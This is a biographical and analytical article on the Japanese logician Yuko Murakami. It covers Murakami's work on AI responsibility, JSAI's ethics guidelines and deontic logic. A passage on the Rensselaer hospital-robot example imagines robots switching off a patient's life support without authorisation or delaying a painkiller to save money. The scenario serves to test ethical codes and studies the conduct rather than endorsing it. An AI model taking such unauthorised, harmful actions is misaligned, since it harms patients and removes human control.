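# Yuko Murakami (村上祐子) on AI ethics and information ethics in Japan

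## Murakami's career and part in Japanese AI ethics bodies

Yuko Murakami (村上祐子) is a Japanese philosopher and logician, and a professor at Rikkyo University's Graduate School of Artificial Intelligence and Science in Tokyo. Their main fields are logic and information ethics, the study of ethical questions about information and computing, including privacy, communication and the professional conduct of engineers. Since the mid-2010s, Murakami has applied both fields to artificial intelligence, especially to the concept of an agent, meaning a person or thing that people credit with an action and may hold responsible for it.

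Murakami took bachelor's and master's degrees in the history and philosophy of science at the University of Tokyo, according to a 2014 speaker biography, the University of Alberta's *Murakami*. A Fulbright scholarship, from the American government's academic exchange programme, supported study in philosophy and logic that led to a PhD in philosophy at Indiana University. Murakami then worked at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a national research institute for computing, followed by Tohoku University in Sendai and then Rikkyo University, according to Rikkyo's staff profiles (Rikkyo University, 2026). Neither biography dates the doctorate or the years at NII.

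The earliest dated posts for Murakami, a philosopher, are at Tohoku University. NII's *Murakami Yuko 村上 祐子*, an entry in Japan's database of publicly funded research, lists an associate professorship in the graduate school of science from 2009 and another in the graduate school of letters from 2013 to 2017. Murakami moved to Rikkyo in 2018, at first as a specially appointed professor in the College of Science. The database lists the present chair from 2019.

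Murakami is easily confused with another 村上祐子, who works at Hiroshima University and whose keywords also include AI and information ethics. NII's database has separate entries for the two, both headed *Murakami Yuko 村上 祐子*, but the Hiroshima researcher has a different researcher number and specialises in educational technology. PhilPeople's *Yuko Murakami*, in a directory of philosophers, includes a 2004 physics paper on electron holography that is evidently someone else's.

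### From logic to artificial intelligence

Within logic, Murakami specialises in deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It studies which conclusions about duty follow from which premises, treating "it is obligatory that" as an operator on sentences, so "forbidden" means "obligatory not to" and "permitted" means "not forbidden". Murakami spoke on its methods to Japan's Philosophy of Science Society in November 2009, and by 2014 the University of Alberta biography listed deontic logic first among their specialities, alongside the logic of questions and the philosophy of information. Murakami's current research at Rikkyo University, as described, is close to deontic logic. It is a deductive account of the logic of the concepts of agent and action, and forms the core of an effort to combine deductive reasoning with inductive reasoning, which generalises from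 cases.

The work in information ethics began in company. In 2012 Murakami was one of the co-authors of 情報倫理入門 (Introduction to Information Ethics), a university textbook that the information ethicist Takushi Otani edited. Otani also led two grant projects on privacy, from 2011 to 2013 and from 2014 to 2017, in which Murakami took part. In all, NII credits Murakami with 17 funded projects, two of them as leader. The earlier of those two, "Advanced logic for philosophy", ran from 2011 to 2014. The later, "Singularity and logic of responsibility", ran from 2015 to 2017, and its title joins the supposed moment at which machine intelligence outstrips the human kind to a logician's question about who answers for what. (The database's total of 187 publications and talks is less useful as a measure, because many items appear twice and several belong to an education researcher, Masayuki Murakami.)

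Murakami turned to AI during that second grant. In July 2015 they gave engineers an overview of automated moral reasoning. In November 2016 they asked another engineering audience whether AI could solve the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Murakami then wrote survey articles for engineers and AI researchers in 2018 and 2019. Their more recent projects, all led by others, concern dual-use (civilian and military) technologies, an information ethics that encourages liberty and tolerance, and AI that monitors pupils' activity in class.

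### The ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence

While Murakami was making this turn, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's main learned society in the field, was working out its own ethics. Its ethics committee first met on 15 December 2014, according to JSAI's log of the committee's sessions, *倫理委員会の開催* (2016). The third meeting, in June 2015, was a public debate. After three more closed meetings between March and the start of June 2016, the committee held another public session on 6 June at the society's annual conference, where it presented a draft code of ethics for AI researchers.

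The committee explained its motives in a short set of slides, JSAI's *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* (What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?). It conceded that AI had no clear definition and that forecasts of its progress varied widely. It worried that, during an AI boom, people outside the field would carelessly put out something like "three laws of AI", and that the subject would become a tool of politics or marketing. A code for researchers gave people one concrete proposal to debate.

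The draft, JSAI's *人工知能研究者の倫理綱領(案)* (2016), had ten articles and opened with a notice that it was not the society's official view. It applied to all AI researchers and developers. They were to be honest about the technical limits of their systems, avoid discrimination, check the results of their work, warn the public of dangers, and act against misuse when they found it. One article tasked them with enlightening society about AI and correcting its mistaken beliefs.

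JSAI published its replies to comments from the debate at the end of June 2016, and on 28 February 2017 it announced that its board had approved a final text, the *人工知能学会 倫理指針* (JSAI Ethical Guidelines). The text now had nine articles and a narrower scope, binding only the society's own members. Its tone was also humbler. The article on enlightening the public was replaced with a commitment by members to learn from the many voices in society and keep up a dialogue with them. The guidelines asked members to strive to remove threats to human safety, which the draft had said researchers must do. A new article covered safety and keeping AI under control.

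The last and most unusual addition was Article 9, under which AI must be able to follow the guidelines just as the society's members do before it can become a member of society or something close to one. The article sets a condition for membership and places no duty on the systems of 2017. It had a small precedent in the draft, whose privacy article applied to "systems containing AI" as well as to the people who build them. The guidelines do not specify who would decide that a machine had met the condition, or what membership would entail.

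The committee took the guidelines to a third public debate on 24 May 2017, at that year's conference, where about half the audience came from outside the society. JSAI's account of the evening, *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論」* (2017), includes a classification by Arisa Ema, a committee member from the University of Tokyo. Ema distinguished the ethics of researchers, which covers misconduct and social responsibility in any science; the ethics of AI, which covers rules for developing AI and its effects on society; and ethical AI, meaning machines that themselves behave morally. Under this scheme, the JSAI guidelines mainly concern the ethics of researchers, except for Article 9, which Ema singled out as their distinctive feature.

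According to JSAI's *お知らせ* (Notices), the committee got a new chair and an updated membership in August 2018, and in 2019 it created an award for work on the ethical, legal and social issues of AI. In April 2023 JSAI issued a message on large generative models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. On 13 June 2026, the day after its fortieth conference, JSAI (2026), ended, the society posted a set of proposals to mark the fortieth anniversary of its founding.

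Murakami has no documented part in writing any of these texts. At the time of the June 2016 debate, the committee had nine members: Toyoaki Nishida, Koichi Hori, Hideaki Takeda, Satoshi Hase, Makoto Shiono, Hiromitsu Hattori, Yutaka Matsuo, Arisa Ema and Katsue Nagakura. Most were academics, but Hase is a novelist and Nagakura a science writer. All nine appeared again in May 2017, seven as panellists and two as moderators, along with three additional panellists. Murakami was not among them. The membership changed in 2018, and the current roster, JSAI's *委員名簿* (2016), lists a chair, Yoji Kiyota of Reitaku University, who took over only in December 2024. Murakami could therefore have joined later, but this is undocumented, and there is no basis for attributing the wording of the guidelines, including Article 9, to Murakami.

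Murakami's documented connection with JSAI consists of an invited talk and a journal article, both listed in the record at NII. They gave the talk, "Humans coexisting with artificial intelligence: the impact on philosophy", on 7 June 2016 at the same conference in Kitakyushu, the day after the debate on the draft code. It bears on who is responsible when an AI system acts. In 2019 the society's journal published their article on the ethics of AI and society. Neither the talk nor the article is evidence that Murakami helped write the society's rules.

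### Government bodies

A similar caution applies to the state's best-known statement on the matter, the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the Japanese government adopted in March 2019. The document is based on human dignity, diversity and sustainability, and sets out seven principles on human-centred use, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. The council responsible for it consists of academics, business people and representatives of civic groups. The Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議」議長、副議長及び構成員について* (2023) lists Shinichi Urakawa among the members in April 2023. He was then an executive at the insurer Sompo Japan and is now a visiting professor in Murakami's graduate school.

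That link may explain why people associate the school with the council. Rikkyo University's profiles mention the council seat for Urakawa but not for Murakami. Short biographies can leave things out, so the omission is weak evidence against Murakami having a seat, but there is no positive evidence for one.

Murakami contributed to official discussions as an invited speaker, though these invitations did not make them a member of a body that drafts rules. On 14 March 2017 they joined a panel at the AI Network Society Promotion Forum, an international symposium of the communications ministry, and spoke about what Japan needed to teach on the ethical, legal and social issues of AI. The panel was part of the ministry's ongoing policy work, which included discussing guidelines for AI developers and scenarios for users. In 2018 Murakami spoke about the philosophical and ethical problems that AI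 raises in Japanese society at a public symposium on brain science and AI at the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists.

### The engineers' committee and international work

The only standing committee in this field that Murakami is documented as belonging to is run by another profession, engineering. It is the research committee on technology, society and ethics (SITE) of the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers (IEICE). Murakami was one of its 18 ordinary members on 22 February 2024, according to IEICE's *技術と社会・倫理研究専門委員会 委員会名簿* (2024). The committee is a research forum where members and guests present papers, not a regulator. Its chair at that date was Otani, the editor of the 2012 textbook. One of its two vice-chairs was Takeo Tatsumi of the Open University of Japan, with whom Murakami has written repeatedly on teaching information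 ethics.

Murakami was active in SITE long before the 2024 list. NII's record lists about a dozen talks at SITE's meetings between 2013 and 2022. They include the July 2015 talk on moral reasoning, the November 2016 talk on the trolley problem, and papers on a logical description of privacy, the independence of robots, and "strong" and "weak" versions of the singularity. These talks are a better guide to how Murakami's ideas about AI developed than the history of the JSAI guidelines. In 2022 SITE held a symposium on whether to revise a code of ethics, as part of an IEICE conference. Murakami spoke there on a digital version of the "banality of evil", the philosopher Hannah Arendt's phrase for wrongdoing by people who do not stop to think.

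Murakami's work abroad has mostly been speaking at conferences. They took part in Around the World 2014, a University of Alberta event in Canada, whose page on Murakami has a biography and a video link but no title for the talk. In October 2016 they gave an invited lecture on AI and culture at the World Humanities Forum in Suwon, South Korea. They had papers at ETHICOMP, an international conference series on computer ethics, in 2017 and 2018, the first on information education for living with robots and the second on privacy and household robots in Japan. A 2019 paper, "Moral Evaluation over an Extended Notion of Agency", won a best-paper award from the European Academy of Management and Business Economics. This was an unexpected venue for a logician, and the award suggests that people who study companies also care about who counts as an agent.

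The 2024 volume of *Tetsugaku*, the Philosophical Association of Japan's journal for readers abroad, lists Murakami as chief editor, with three deputies. The volume's theme was world philosophy, and its opening article was about ethical education in multicultural societies. Murakami wrote about philosophy in Japanese higher education for the journal's first volume in 2017, and has lectured in Germany and to the American Philosophical Association on women in Japanese philosophy.

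## Who is responsible when an AI system acts

Murakami answers this question most fully in *人工知能と共存する人間* (Humans coexisting with artificial intelligence), a two-page paper for their talk at the JSAI conference in June 2016. Murakami argues that logic and engineering cannot determine which things are responsible agents. A society decides that by agreement, and its members can take part in the decision only if they understand what the machines around them are doing.

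### One act, one agent

Murakami starts from the game of Go. When a Go program plays a match, a person may sit at the board and put each stone where the program indicates. Aja Huang of Google DeepMind did this in March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Such a person performs the act of placing a stone, but does not perform the act of choosing the move. If they put the stone on the wrong point, they answer for the slip. If the program picks a dreadful move and they place the stone correctly, nobody blames them. One could even say, Murakami adds, that the AI is using the human. People already assign responsibility act by act, and a machine in the middle does not change that. (Huang was also one of AlphaGo's main programmers, and so had some responsibility for its moves, but as a programmer.)

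This works as long as each act has a single agent with a single body. Murakami thinks AI combined with machinery forces people to re-examine that assumption. In Denosen, a series of shogi (Japanese chess) matches between programs and professionals, a robot arm moved the pieces. There was only one arm, but the organisers could have run several at once and got nearly the same physical act from each. Learning raises a similar difficulty. People pass on what they have learned imperfectly, whereas Google was already developing systems that merge what many agents learn in parallel, which makes it hard to say which machine learned what.

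If a company runs a thousand identical delivery vans and one hits a cyclist, the fault may lie in that van or in the system they all share, and the vans may also have affected one another's decisions. Murakami asks whether people should accept the system as fit for use again once engineers have repaired it. Murakami concludes that one can still count the physical copies, but that information does not divide into individuals in the same way. If a person makes a mistake with an AI's help, responsibility might lie with the person, with the person and the AI jointly, or with the AI and its developers.

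The same difficulty arises in criminal law. Koki Nezu, in *博士論文「AI の刑事責任」要旨*, the summary of a doctoral thesis on the criminal responsibility of AI, asks whether each robot in a network is one person or the whole network is. If a court punished one robot by ordering its reprogramming, and the new program then went to every copy, "innocent" machines would be punished too. Nezu objects that this would be collective responsibility, which has no place in modern criminal punishment. The example supports Murakami's point, since the court would have to decide whether to treat each robot or the whole network as the offender before it could blame anyone, and the way the robots are connected would not settle that question.

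### Naming an agent

Murakami rejects the argument that humans carry all the responsibility for anything they do jointly with an AI because machines are never conscious. On this argument, people who lose consciousness lose their judgement, and the law does not hold them responsible for what they do in that state, so machines that are never conscious are never agents. Murakami calls the dispute over machine consciousness merely apparent and adopts a social constructivist account, on which a society constructs consciousness. On this account, a machine can be conscious just as a human is. It does not need to be alive, and what matters is that people name it as an agent.

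The name matters because people who all link it to the same thing can each form an idea of what that thing knows and intends, and can discuss it with one another.

Murakami adds that private communication cannot achieve this, because it produces only mutual knowledge, and a society needs common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For example, if a hospital tells each nurse in a separate message that a robot, Kiku, is now in charge of checking the night medicines, every nurse knows this but none knows whether the others do. A nurse who finds an error therefore cannot assume that a colleague will understand the complaint "Kiku missed it". If the hospital instead announces the arrangement at a staff meeting, each nurse hears it and sees the others hear it, so they can all treat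 Kiku as the one in charge.

A society can also make something an agent formally, by granting it legal personality, the status that lets a company hold rights and duties. Murakami says that if a society did this for an AI, there would be nothing left to discuss about its consciousness. They refer to Google's self-driving car as if it already had this status. They were probably thinking of a February 2016 letter in which the American road-safety regulator told Google that it would count the software as the "driver" under certain vehicle standards. That is much less than legal personality, since the software still could not own property or be sued.

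Murakami claims that societies decide both whom to hold responsible and whether a machine is conscious. The first claim has good support, because societies already decide whether to hold companies responsible. The second is much harder to accept. If consciousness means felt experience, such as pain, naming a machine does not seem able to create it, just as refusing to name an animal could not take it away. Murakami adopts this theory of consciousness without arguing for it, but their view of responsibility does not depend on it. Later in the paper, they write that consciousness does not determine what counts as an agent, and that an agent is anything, human or machine, to which society has granted the capacity to act.

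Murakami does not treat the decision as arbitrary. Four days before the JSAI talk, in *Independence of robots*, Murakami (2016) told engineers that a responsible robot would need a coherent understanding of the physical world and of the social functions of things. The Japanese abstract of that talk says that humans, too, must know what things are for and whether they can use them on the spot in order to act in society. A camera can detect a ticket barrier without detecting that it is there to stop people who have not paid. Murakami thought that the robots of 2016 lacked this understanding, and that a database of basic social structure would be the key to assigning them agency. The two texts are consistent if naming something an agent makes it one and competence is a good reason for naming it, although Murakami does not say this explicitly.

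Because common knowledge is needed, their main practical demand is human readability (人間可読化), which means presenting a machine's results in a form people can understand. If people cannot understand what a machine has communicated, they cannot know that others have understood it either, and no common knowledge forms. A log that only the machine's engineers can decode would therefore not be enough.

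Readable output helps only if people examine it, and Murakami had reason to doubt that they would. In a 2016 paper on information education, Tatsumi, Murakami and Otani observed that many users do not know how a system works, or have given up trying to find out, and tend to accept its results even when nobody can explain them. In 2017 Murakami chaired the session *Living with Robots* at the CEPE/ETHICOMP conference, and its call for papers accordingly asked for work on the human side of the interface as well as the machine side.

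### How far a machine can judge

Murakami next asks how much moral judgement a machine can exercise, using two four-level scales. The first scale sorts machines. Murakami credits it to "Moore 2010", which is missing from the paper's reference list. This is almost certainly the American philosopher James Moor, who published a well-known classification of ethical machines in 2006. Moor's version and Murakami's compare as follows.

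| Level | Murakami's version | Moor's classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People judge the results of what the machine does | Ethical-impact agent: its actions have moral effects |
| 2 | The machine contains moral judgements as data | Implicit ethical agent: its designers have built in safe behaviour, as in an autopilot |
| 3 | The machine has an automated system for moral reasoning | Explicit ethical agent: it represents moral considerations and reasons with them |
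| 4 | The machine has human-like reasoning and the capacity for responsibility | Full ethical agent: it also has consciousness, intentionality and free will |

Murakami's version differs most from Moor's in the top category, the full ethical agent. Moor describes this agent partly by its consciousness, while Murakami mentions only reasoning and responsibility. The change suits Murakami's argument, but a reader could easily mistake it for Moor's own view. Murakami reports that research could at best produce moral reasoning systems and would struggle to reach the human level.

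A later project gives a reason to doubt that reasoning is the right thing to measure. Murakami was a co-investigator on the project, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and is described in Minao Kukita's report *Updating the concept of morality based on science*. The team concluded that emotions, bodies and social surroundings shape human moral judgement along with reason, and that this creates a difficulty for the very idea of "making machines ethical".

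The second scale sorts problems by how much someone has settled before the machine begins:

1. The standard of value is given, and the machine searches for the best option.
2. The possibilities are given, and the machine evaluates them.
3. The problem is given, but the machine has to set its scope before evaluating the possibilities within it.
4. The machine has to decide what the problem is, then set the scope and evaluate.

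A self-driving car can meet all four. Hideaki Sato, in *自動運転車とトロリー問題* (Self-driving cars and the trolley problem), describes a car that brakes to avoid a collision, steers left or right if braking is not enough, and takes the least damaging course if it cannot avoid a crash. In his example, another car comes towards it the wrong way down a one-way street. If the designers have already given each course a damage score, say three for left and five for right, the car only has to find the lower number. Murakami compares such tasks to checking whether a formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under a given interpretation, which machines do far faster than people.

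The task is harder if the designers supply only the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Swerving left might carry a one-in-ten risk of killing a pedestrian, while swerving right is certain to break a passenger's leg. The car then has to work out the value of each course. Murakami notes that their own 2005 logic of obligation covers such problems, and that a working system exists, provided someone supplies the range of possibilities and the estimates.

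On a real street, nobody has listed the people the car should consider. It would have to decide whether to include the driver behind, who may brake too late, or the people inside the shop on the corner, and adding either could reverse the ranking. The problem might instead be how fast the car enters such streets, or a junction so badly marked that drivers often turn the wrong way. To recognize this, the car would have to decide what the problem is, which is the hardest task on Murakami's scale.

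Even a well-defined problem may need numbers that nobody can get. If a certain fault kills someone once in every 100 million kilometres, engineers would need about 300 million kilometres of driving without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher. (The chance of seeing no deaths over *n* kilometres at a rate *r* is about *e* to the power −*nr*, which falls to 5% when *nr* is about 3.) Murakami places such questions in trans-science, which covers questions that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot settle. People deal with what science leaves open through social agreement, and Murakami infers that a moral machine could work in society only on the basis of such agreements. Murakami expects society to reject a fully autonomous machine, much as it rejects selfish, uncooperative people whom nobody can communicate with.

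This gives Murakami a second argument for human readability. Machine learning can produce results that no human would have thought of, and unforeseen problems need a new social judgement. People therefore have to be able to understand the results and bring them into their procedures for reaching agreement. Murakami thinks these procedures also require laws that cover AI systems as agents. Murakami also thinks AI may help by estimating risks and damage that people could not estimate before, but insists that a variety of people should always take part in the decision.

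AI systems in 2026 can do much of what Murakami thought was beyond them. A general-purpose model can identify the moral issues in a messy description of a situation, suggest options that nobody listed, and defend one of them in ordinary language. It can often recognise from a photograph what a place or an object is for. Models working as agents complete long tasks and settle many of the intermediate questions themselves. Models can also easily produce readable explanations, although these may not match how they reached their answers.

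### The singularity and electronic persons

Murakami developed these ideas during their grant project on the singularity and responsibility. The singularity was a popular subject in Japan at the time. In January 2015 the magazine of the country's information processing society ran a special feature on whether it was 30 years away. The editor, Masahiko Tsukamoto, described the singularity as an explosive growth of science and technology that would follow once computers surpassed human intelligence. Hiroshi Nakagawa suggests in *AI 倫理指針の動向とパーソナル AI エージェント* (Trends in AI ethics guidelines and personal AI agents) that worries about such machines may also have encouraged organisations to write ethics guidelines from about 2016.

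In the project's final report, *Singularity and logic of responsibility*, Murakami (2019) used "the singularity argument" to mean the claim that AI will annihilate humanity, a narrower sense than Tsukamoto's. Murakami judged that this claim had "little evidence" and rested on immature argument. Murakami said the project had pointed out the gaps, but the published summary does not list them, so readers cannot check the judgement in detail. Experts in 2026 still disagree widely about the risk of extinction, but many leading researchers take it seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 5%.

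The project's more constructive conclusion was that AI would require people to revise the concepts of personality, humanity and responsibility. Murakami wrote that proposals by the German government and the "EU congress" to consider "e-personality" were vindicating this conclusion. Murakami does not identify the German proposal. The European proposal is evidently the European Parliament's resolution of February 2017, which asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause.

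More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission did not propose it as law. In October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on the people and organisations that supply and use AI, and a directive of the same year makes manufacturers liable for defective software. The claim of vindication was therefore premature. Europe did make a social decision about who counts as an agent, as one would expect from Murakami's theory, but it decided that AI systems do not.

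Murakami's later statements are more cautious. In a December 2018 talk to engineers on AI and the concept of a person, they accepted that AI can upset tacit assumptions about persons, but placed criticism of those assumptions within the history of philosophy instead of treating it as something new that came with AI. Their latest documented statement on the subject is a lecture at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology in autumn 2023. On one slide, first used in 2016, Murakami asks whether AI can be an agent and what a moral agent is. In the closing slides, they leave these questions open and conclude that humans must work out how to use AI. The closing slides do not mention machine consciousness or electronic persons.

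### Blame, punishment and protection for makers

Many critics would reply that a society cannot make a machine a responsible agent just by agreeing to, because responsibility involves blame and a machine cannot properly be blamed. Sato sets out several versions of this objection in *人工知能の罪* (The guilt of artificial intelligence). Some criminal lawyers see no point in punishing an AI that does not feel punishment as a burden. The information scholar Toru Nishigaki holds that moral agents need free will. In his view, living things make their own internal rules, which no one can fully predict, whereas humans design an AI and can in principle predict it. Victims also forgive more readily when they sense remorse, and Sato asks whether anyone could sense it in a chatbot's apology.

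Sato's own answer comes close to Murakami's. A court may find that a driver who hit a group of children breached the duty of care, even if the driver was not drunk, speeding or on the phone. Following the philosopher Yoshimichi Nakajima, Sato argues that the court constructs the driver's state of mind after the event, rather than discovering it, so that the search for someone responsible can end. Society could construct something like free will for an AI in the same way, if it found the result reasonable.

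But a society can construct agents badly. Sato recalls that medieval European courts tried animals under the same procedure as people. The legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya explains that this now seems pointless because the law guides conduct by letting people foresee and avoid punishment, which animals cannot do. The ability to respond to rules in this way is a better test for AI than consciousness, and Murakami's condition that a robot should understand social functions is similar. A system that can grasp a rule and change its behaviour in response is more plausibly an agent than an animal is, whether or not the system feels anything.

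The objection also loses force once one separates the meanings of "responsibility", as the legal theorist Hirohide Takikawa does in an analysis that Sato uses. Something can be responsible in the sense that it caused an event, can properly be blamed, must bear a burden such as compensation, or has a duty before anything happens. A society can assign burdens and duties by agreement, as it does with companies, but it cannot decide by agreement what caused a crash, and it is at least doubtful that it can make a machine feel remorse. Murakami's texts do not draw these distinctions. Their account is convincing for burdens and duties, but they contain no developed reply to someone who thinks blame requires an inner life.

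Other critics worry about how legal personality for AI would affect humans. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that people could use artificial persons as a shield against liability. A manufacturer could direct claims to a robot that has no money and cannot suffer from losing its case. Nezu recommends such a shield, but only in criminal law and as a deliberate fiction. If an AI caused harm that no one could control, the court would treat the AI as a free third party and would not attribute the harm to the user or maker behind it. Nezu compares the AI's responsibility to a breakwater. Nezu argues that people use self-driving technology to lighten their task, so it would be perverse if using it put them at greater risk of punishment than driving themselves.

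Shared liability can also spread the risk, without giving AI products legal personality. In a 2017 JSAI paper on product liability, Masaharu Yoshioka of Hokkaido University proposed that manufacturers and users share responsibility for an AI product's decisions.

Murakami does not discuss the danger that a company could use an AI as a shield by passing all its responsibility to the machine, but the Go example contains part of an answer. The program's choice of a bad move does not excuse a person who misplaces a stone. By the same reasoning, naming an AI as the agent of one act would leave its makers responsible for designing and testing it, and its owner for deciding where to use it. This would still not settle who pays when everyone has done their part properly and the machine causes harm. Murakami leaves that to law and social agreement, without saying what the law should be.

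## Murakami's logic of obligation and choice

Murakami was working on the logic of action more than ten years before asking JSAI's members who is responsible for a Go program's moves. In the early work, Murakami took agents for granted and studied what they ought to do. In papers from 2021 and 2023, Murakami used similar tools to define an agent. Both stages of the work represent time as a tree.

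### Branching time and STIT

In a branching-time model, a moment is the state of the whole world at an instant, and a history is one complete course of events. Histories can share a past and then diverge, but they never rejoin, so each moment has one past and may have many futures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) traces the idea to a letter that Saul Kripke wrote to the logician Arthur Prior in 1958.

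In an invented example, Aiko is holding a confidential letter at moment m0, and she can post it or burn it. If she posts it, a sorting machine may later route it correctly or send it to a stranger, who reads it.

```
              ┌── m2    history h1: the letter arrives
      ┌── m1 ─┤
      │       └── m3    history h2: a stranger reads it
 m0 ──┤
      └── m4            history h3: Aiko burns it
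```

At m0, "the letter will arrive" is true on h1 but false on h2 and h3. Logicians therefore evaluate sentences at a moment and a history together, such as (m0, h1).

STIT (short for "sees to it that") logic, which the philosopher Nuel Belnap and his collaborators developed, adds agents to the tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) explains that an agent usually cannot select a single future, but can rule some out. The model represents this with a partition, which divides the histories through a moment into cells that do not overlap. Aiko's partition at m0 is {{h1, h2}, {h3}}. She can choose between posting and burning, but not between h1 and h2, because they have not yet separated.

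Write C(h) for the cell that contains history h, and ⟦A⟧ for the set of histories through the moment on which A is true. Then:

- On the simpler reading, the "Chellas stit", an agent sees to it that A if C(h) ⊆ ⟦A⟧. In words, A is true on every history that the agent's act leaves open.
- The "deliberative stit" adds that A must be false on at least one history through the moment, so that the agent could have made a difference.

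On h1, Aiko sees to it that she posts the letter. She does not see to it that the letter arrives, even though it does, because the same act could have led to h2.

### Murakami's axioms for what an agent ought to do

Standard deontic logic treats a duty as whatever is true in all morally ideal worlds. Suppose h1 is worth 10, h3 is worth 5, and h2, on which a stranger reads the letter, is worth 0. Aiko posts the letter on h1, the only ideal history, so it ought to be that she posts it. But posting it is poor advice if letters often go astray. In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) showed that what an agent ought to do is different from what it ought to be that the agent does.

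Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, had already taken a better test from the theory of choice under uncertainty. One option dominates another if its results are never worse, whatever other agents do at that moment, and are sometimes better. Nobody else is choosing at m0, so Aiko only needs to compare the possible values of posting, 10 and 0, with the value of burning, 5. Neither option dominates, so she has no duty to post or to burn. If she writes the letter in code, a stranger can't understand it and h2 is also worth 5. Posting then dominates, and she ought to post.

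Horty had specified when such statements are true. In *Utilitarian Deontic Logic*, a conference paper published in a 2005 volume, Murakami (2004) gave axioms for deriving them. Murakami (2007) explained how this worked in the slides of a later talk, *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*. Murakami replaced the tree with a set of possible worlds, gave each agent a partition of that set, and assigned each world a number for its value. The axioms cover what is true in every world, what each agent sees to, what each agent ought to see to, and how these interact. One of them, independence of agents, requires that any combination of the agents' choices be possible.

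Murakami proved that the axioms are complete, meaning that they yield every formula true in all such models, and that the logic is decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any formula is a theorem. The proof showed that every consistent formula has a finite model in which each world has the value 0 or 1, so the logic has the same theorems whether it uses a fine scale of values or only "good" and "bad". Murakami noted that the axioms also stay the same if each agent has their own values, so an egoist reasons by the same rules as a utilitarian.

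In the slides' first example of the test, each natural number *n* is an option worth *n*, so no option is best. The agent ought to choose a number above 2, because for every number that isn't, there is a better one that is, and all numbers better than that are also above 2. But the agent has no duty to choose an even number, since there is always a better odd one. In the second example, someone can go to Britain for a job in logic or stay in Japan for a job outside it, and neither option dominates. Dropping the non-logic option makes Britain dominant, but then no world realises some combinations of choices, which breaks the independence axiom.

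In 2004 Murakami concluded that the system they had axiomatised made no essential difference to standard deontic logic and suffered from the same paradoxes. One is Ross's paradox. "Aiko posts the letter" logically implies "Aiko posts the letter or burns it", and in these logics a duty to post the letter therefore implies a duty to post it or burn it. Aiko could then apparently meet the second duty by burning a letter she ought to post.

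Deliberative stit seems to help because, in the tree above, Aiko posts or burns the letter on every history, so she cannot see to it that she does one or the other. Murakami pointed out that the paradox returns if people can have a duty only to do what they are able to do. For Aiko to be able to see to it that she posts or burns the letter, there must be another history on which she does neither, such as one where she leaves it on her desk. But if there is such a history, she sees to it that she posts or burns the letter by posting it.

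Murakami's remedy was a stricter operator, which requires an agent's option to match the description of the act exactly. The cell {h1, h2} contains exactly the histories on which Aiko posts the letter, but no cell contains exactly those on which she posts or burns it. Murakami had worked out this logic in a 2005 doctoral dissertation at Indiana, *Modal Logic of Partitions*, and had shown that it too is axiomatisable and decidable. The drawback is that if burning the letter would also have cleared it off the desk, Aiko does not count as seeing to it that the letter leaves the desk when she posts it.

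The early system also leaves out what agents know. Later logicians added knowledge and belief to Horty's theory, and *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) is built on the principle that people who do not know how to fulfil an obligation should be excused. If Aiko faces two identical slots, one for a postbox and one for a rubbish chute, she can post her letter but may not know how.

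### The hospital robots

A group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State applied the logic to robot ethics. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that robots perform only actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic that people have chosen. They adopted Horty's logic as Murakami had axiomatised it, and called it MADL, for "Murakami-axiomatized" deontic logic. They wrote their own rules of proof for it, and Arkoudas and Bringsjord had a working implementation in 2005.

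Their example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient who is on life support but recovering. R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. R1 could switch off the life support without authorisation, to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and R2 could delay the drug to save money.

The designers rank the four outcomes. It is best if both robots care for their patients, bad if only R2 fails, worse if only R1 fails, and worst if both fail. The theorem prover then checks whether each of four ethical codes guarantees the best outcome.

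| Code | What it requires | Guarantees the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | No |
| O | R2 does not delay the drug | No |
| J* | J, and R2 delays the drug | No |
| O* | O, and R1 does not end life support | Yes |

Code O fails because it leaves R1 free to kill its patient.

In 2007, Murakami described the result modestly, saying that the system picks out a code that produces a desirable outcome. People still have to write the codes and rank the outcomes. The proof also assumes that the robots carry out their strict obligations, so it shows what obedient robots would bring about but doesn't guarantee that a real robot will obey. The ranking uses plus and minus signs, which Bringsjord and colleagues chose to avoid committing to utilitarianism, so the example makes little use of Horty's account of value.

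The group acknowledged that the method did not yet cover what robots should do after someone has broken a rule, and illustrated this with a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery, and it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he will. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient this. Jones does not perform it. This situation is possible, but standard deontic logic implies both that Jones ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to. Murakami's 2004 conclusion suggests that moving to Horty's operators alone would not solve the problem.

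By 2017, work on automated ethics was also using a richer language, the deontic cognitive event calculus, as in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues thought machines would be unable to work directly with ordinary English for the foreseeable future. Language models now routinely work with it, but they do not come with a proof that they will follow the rules they read.

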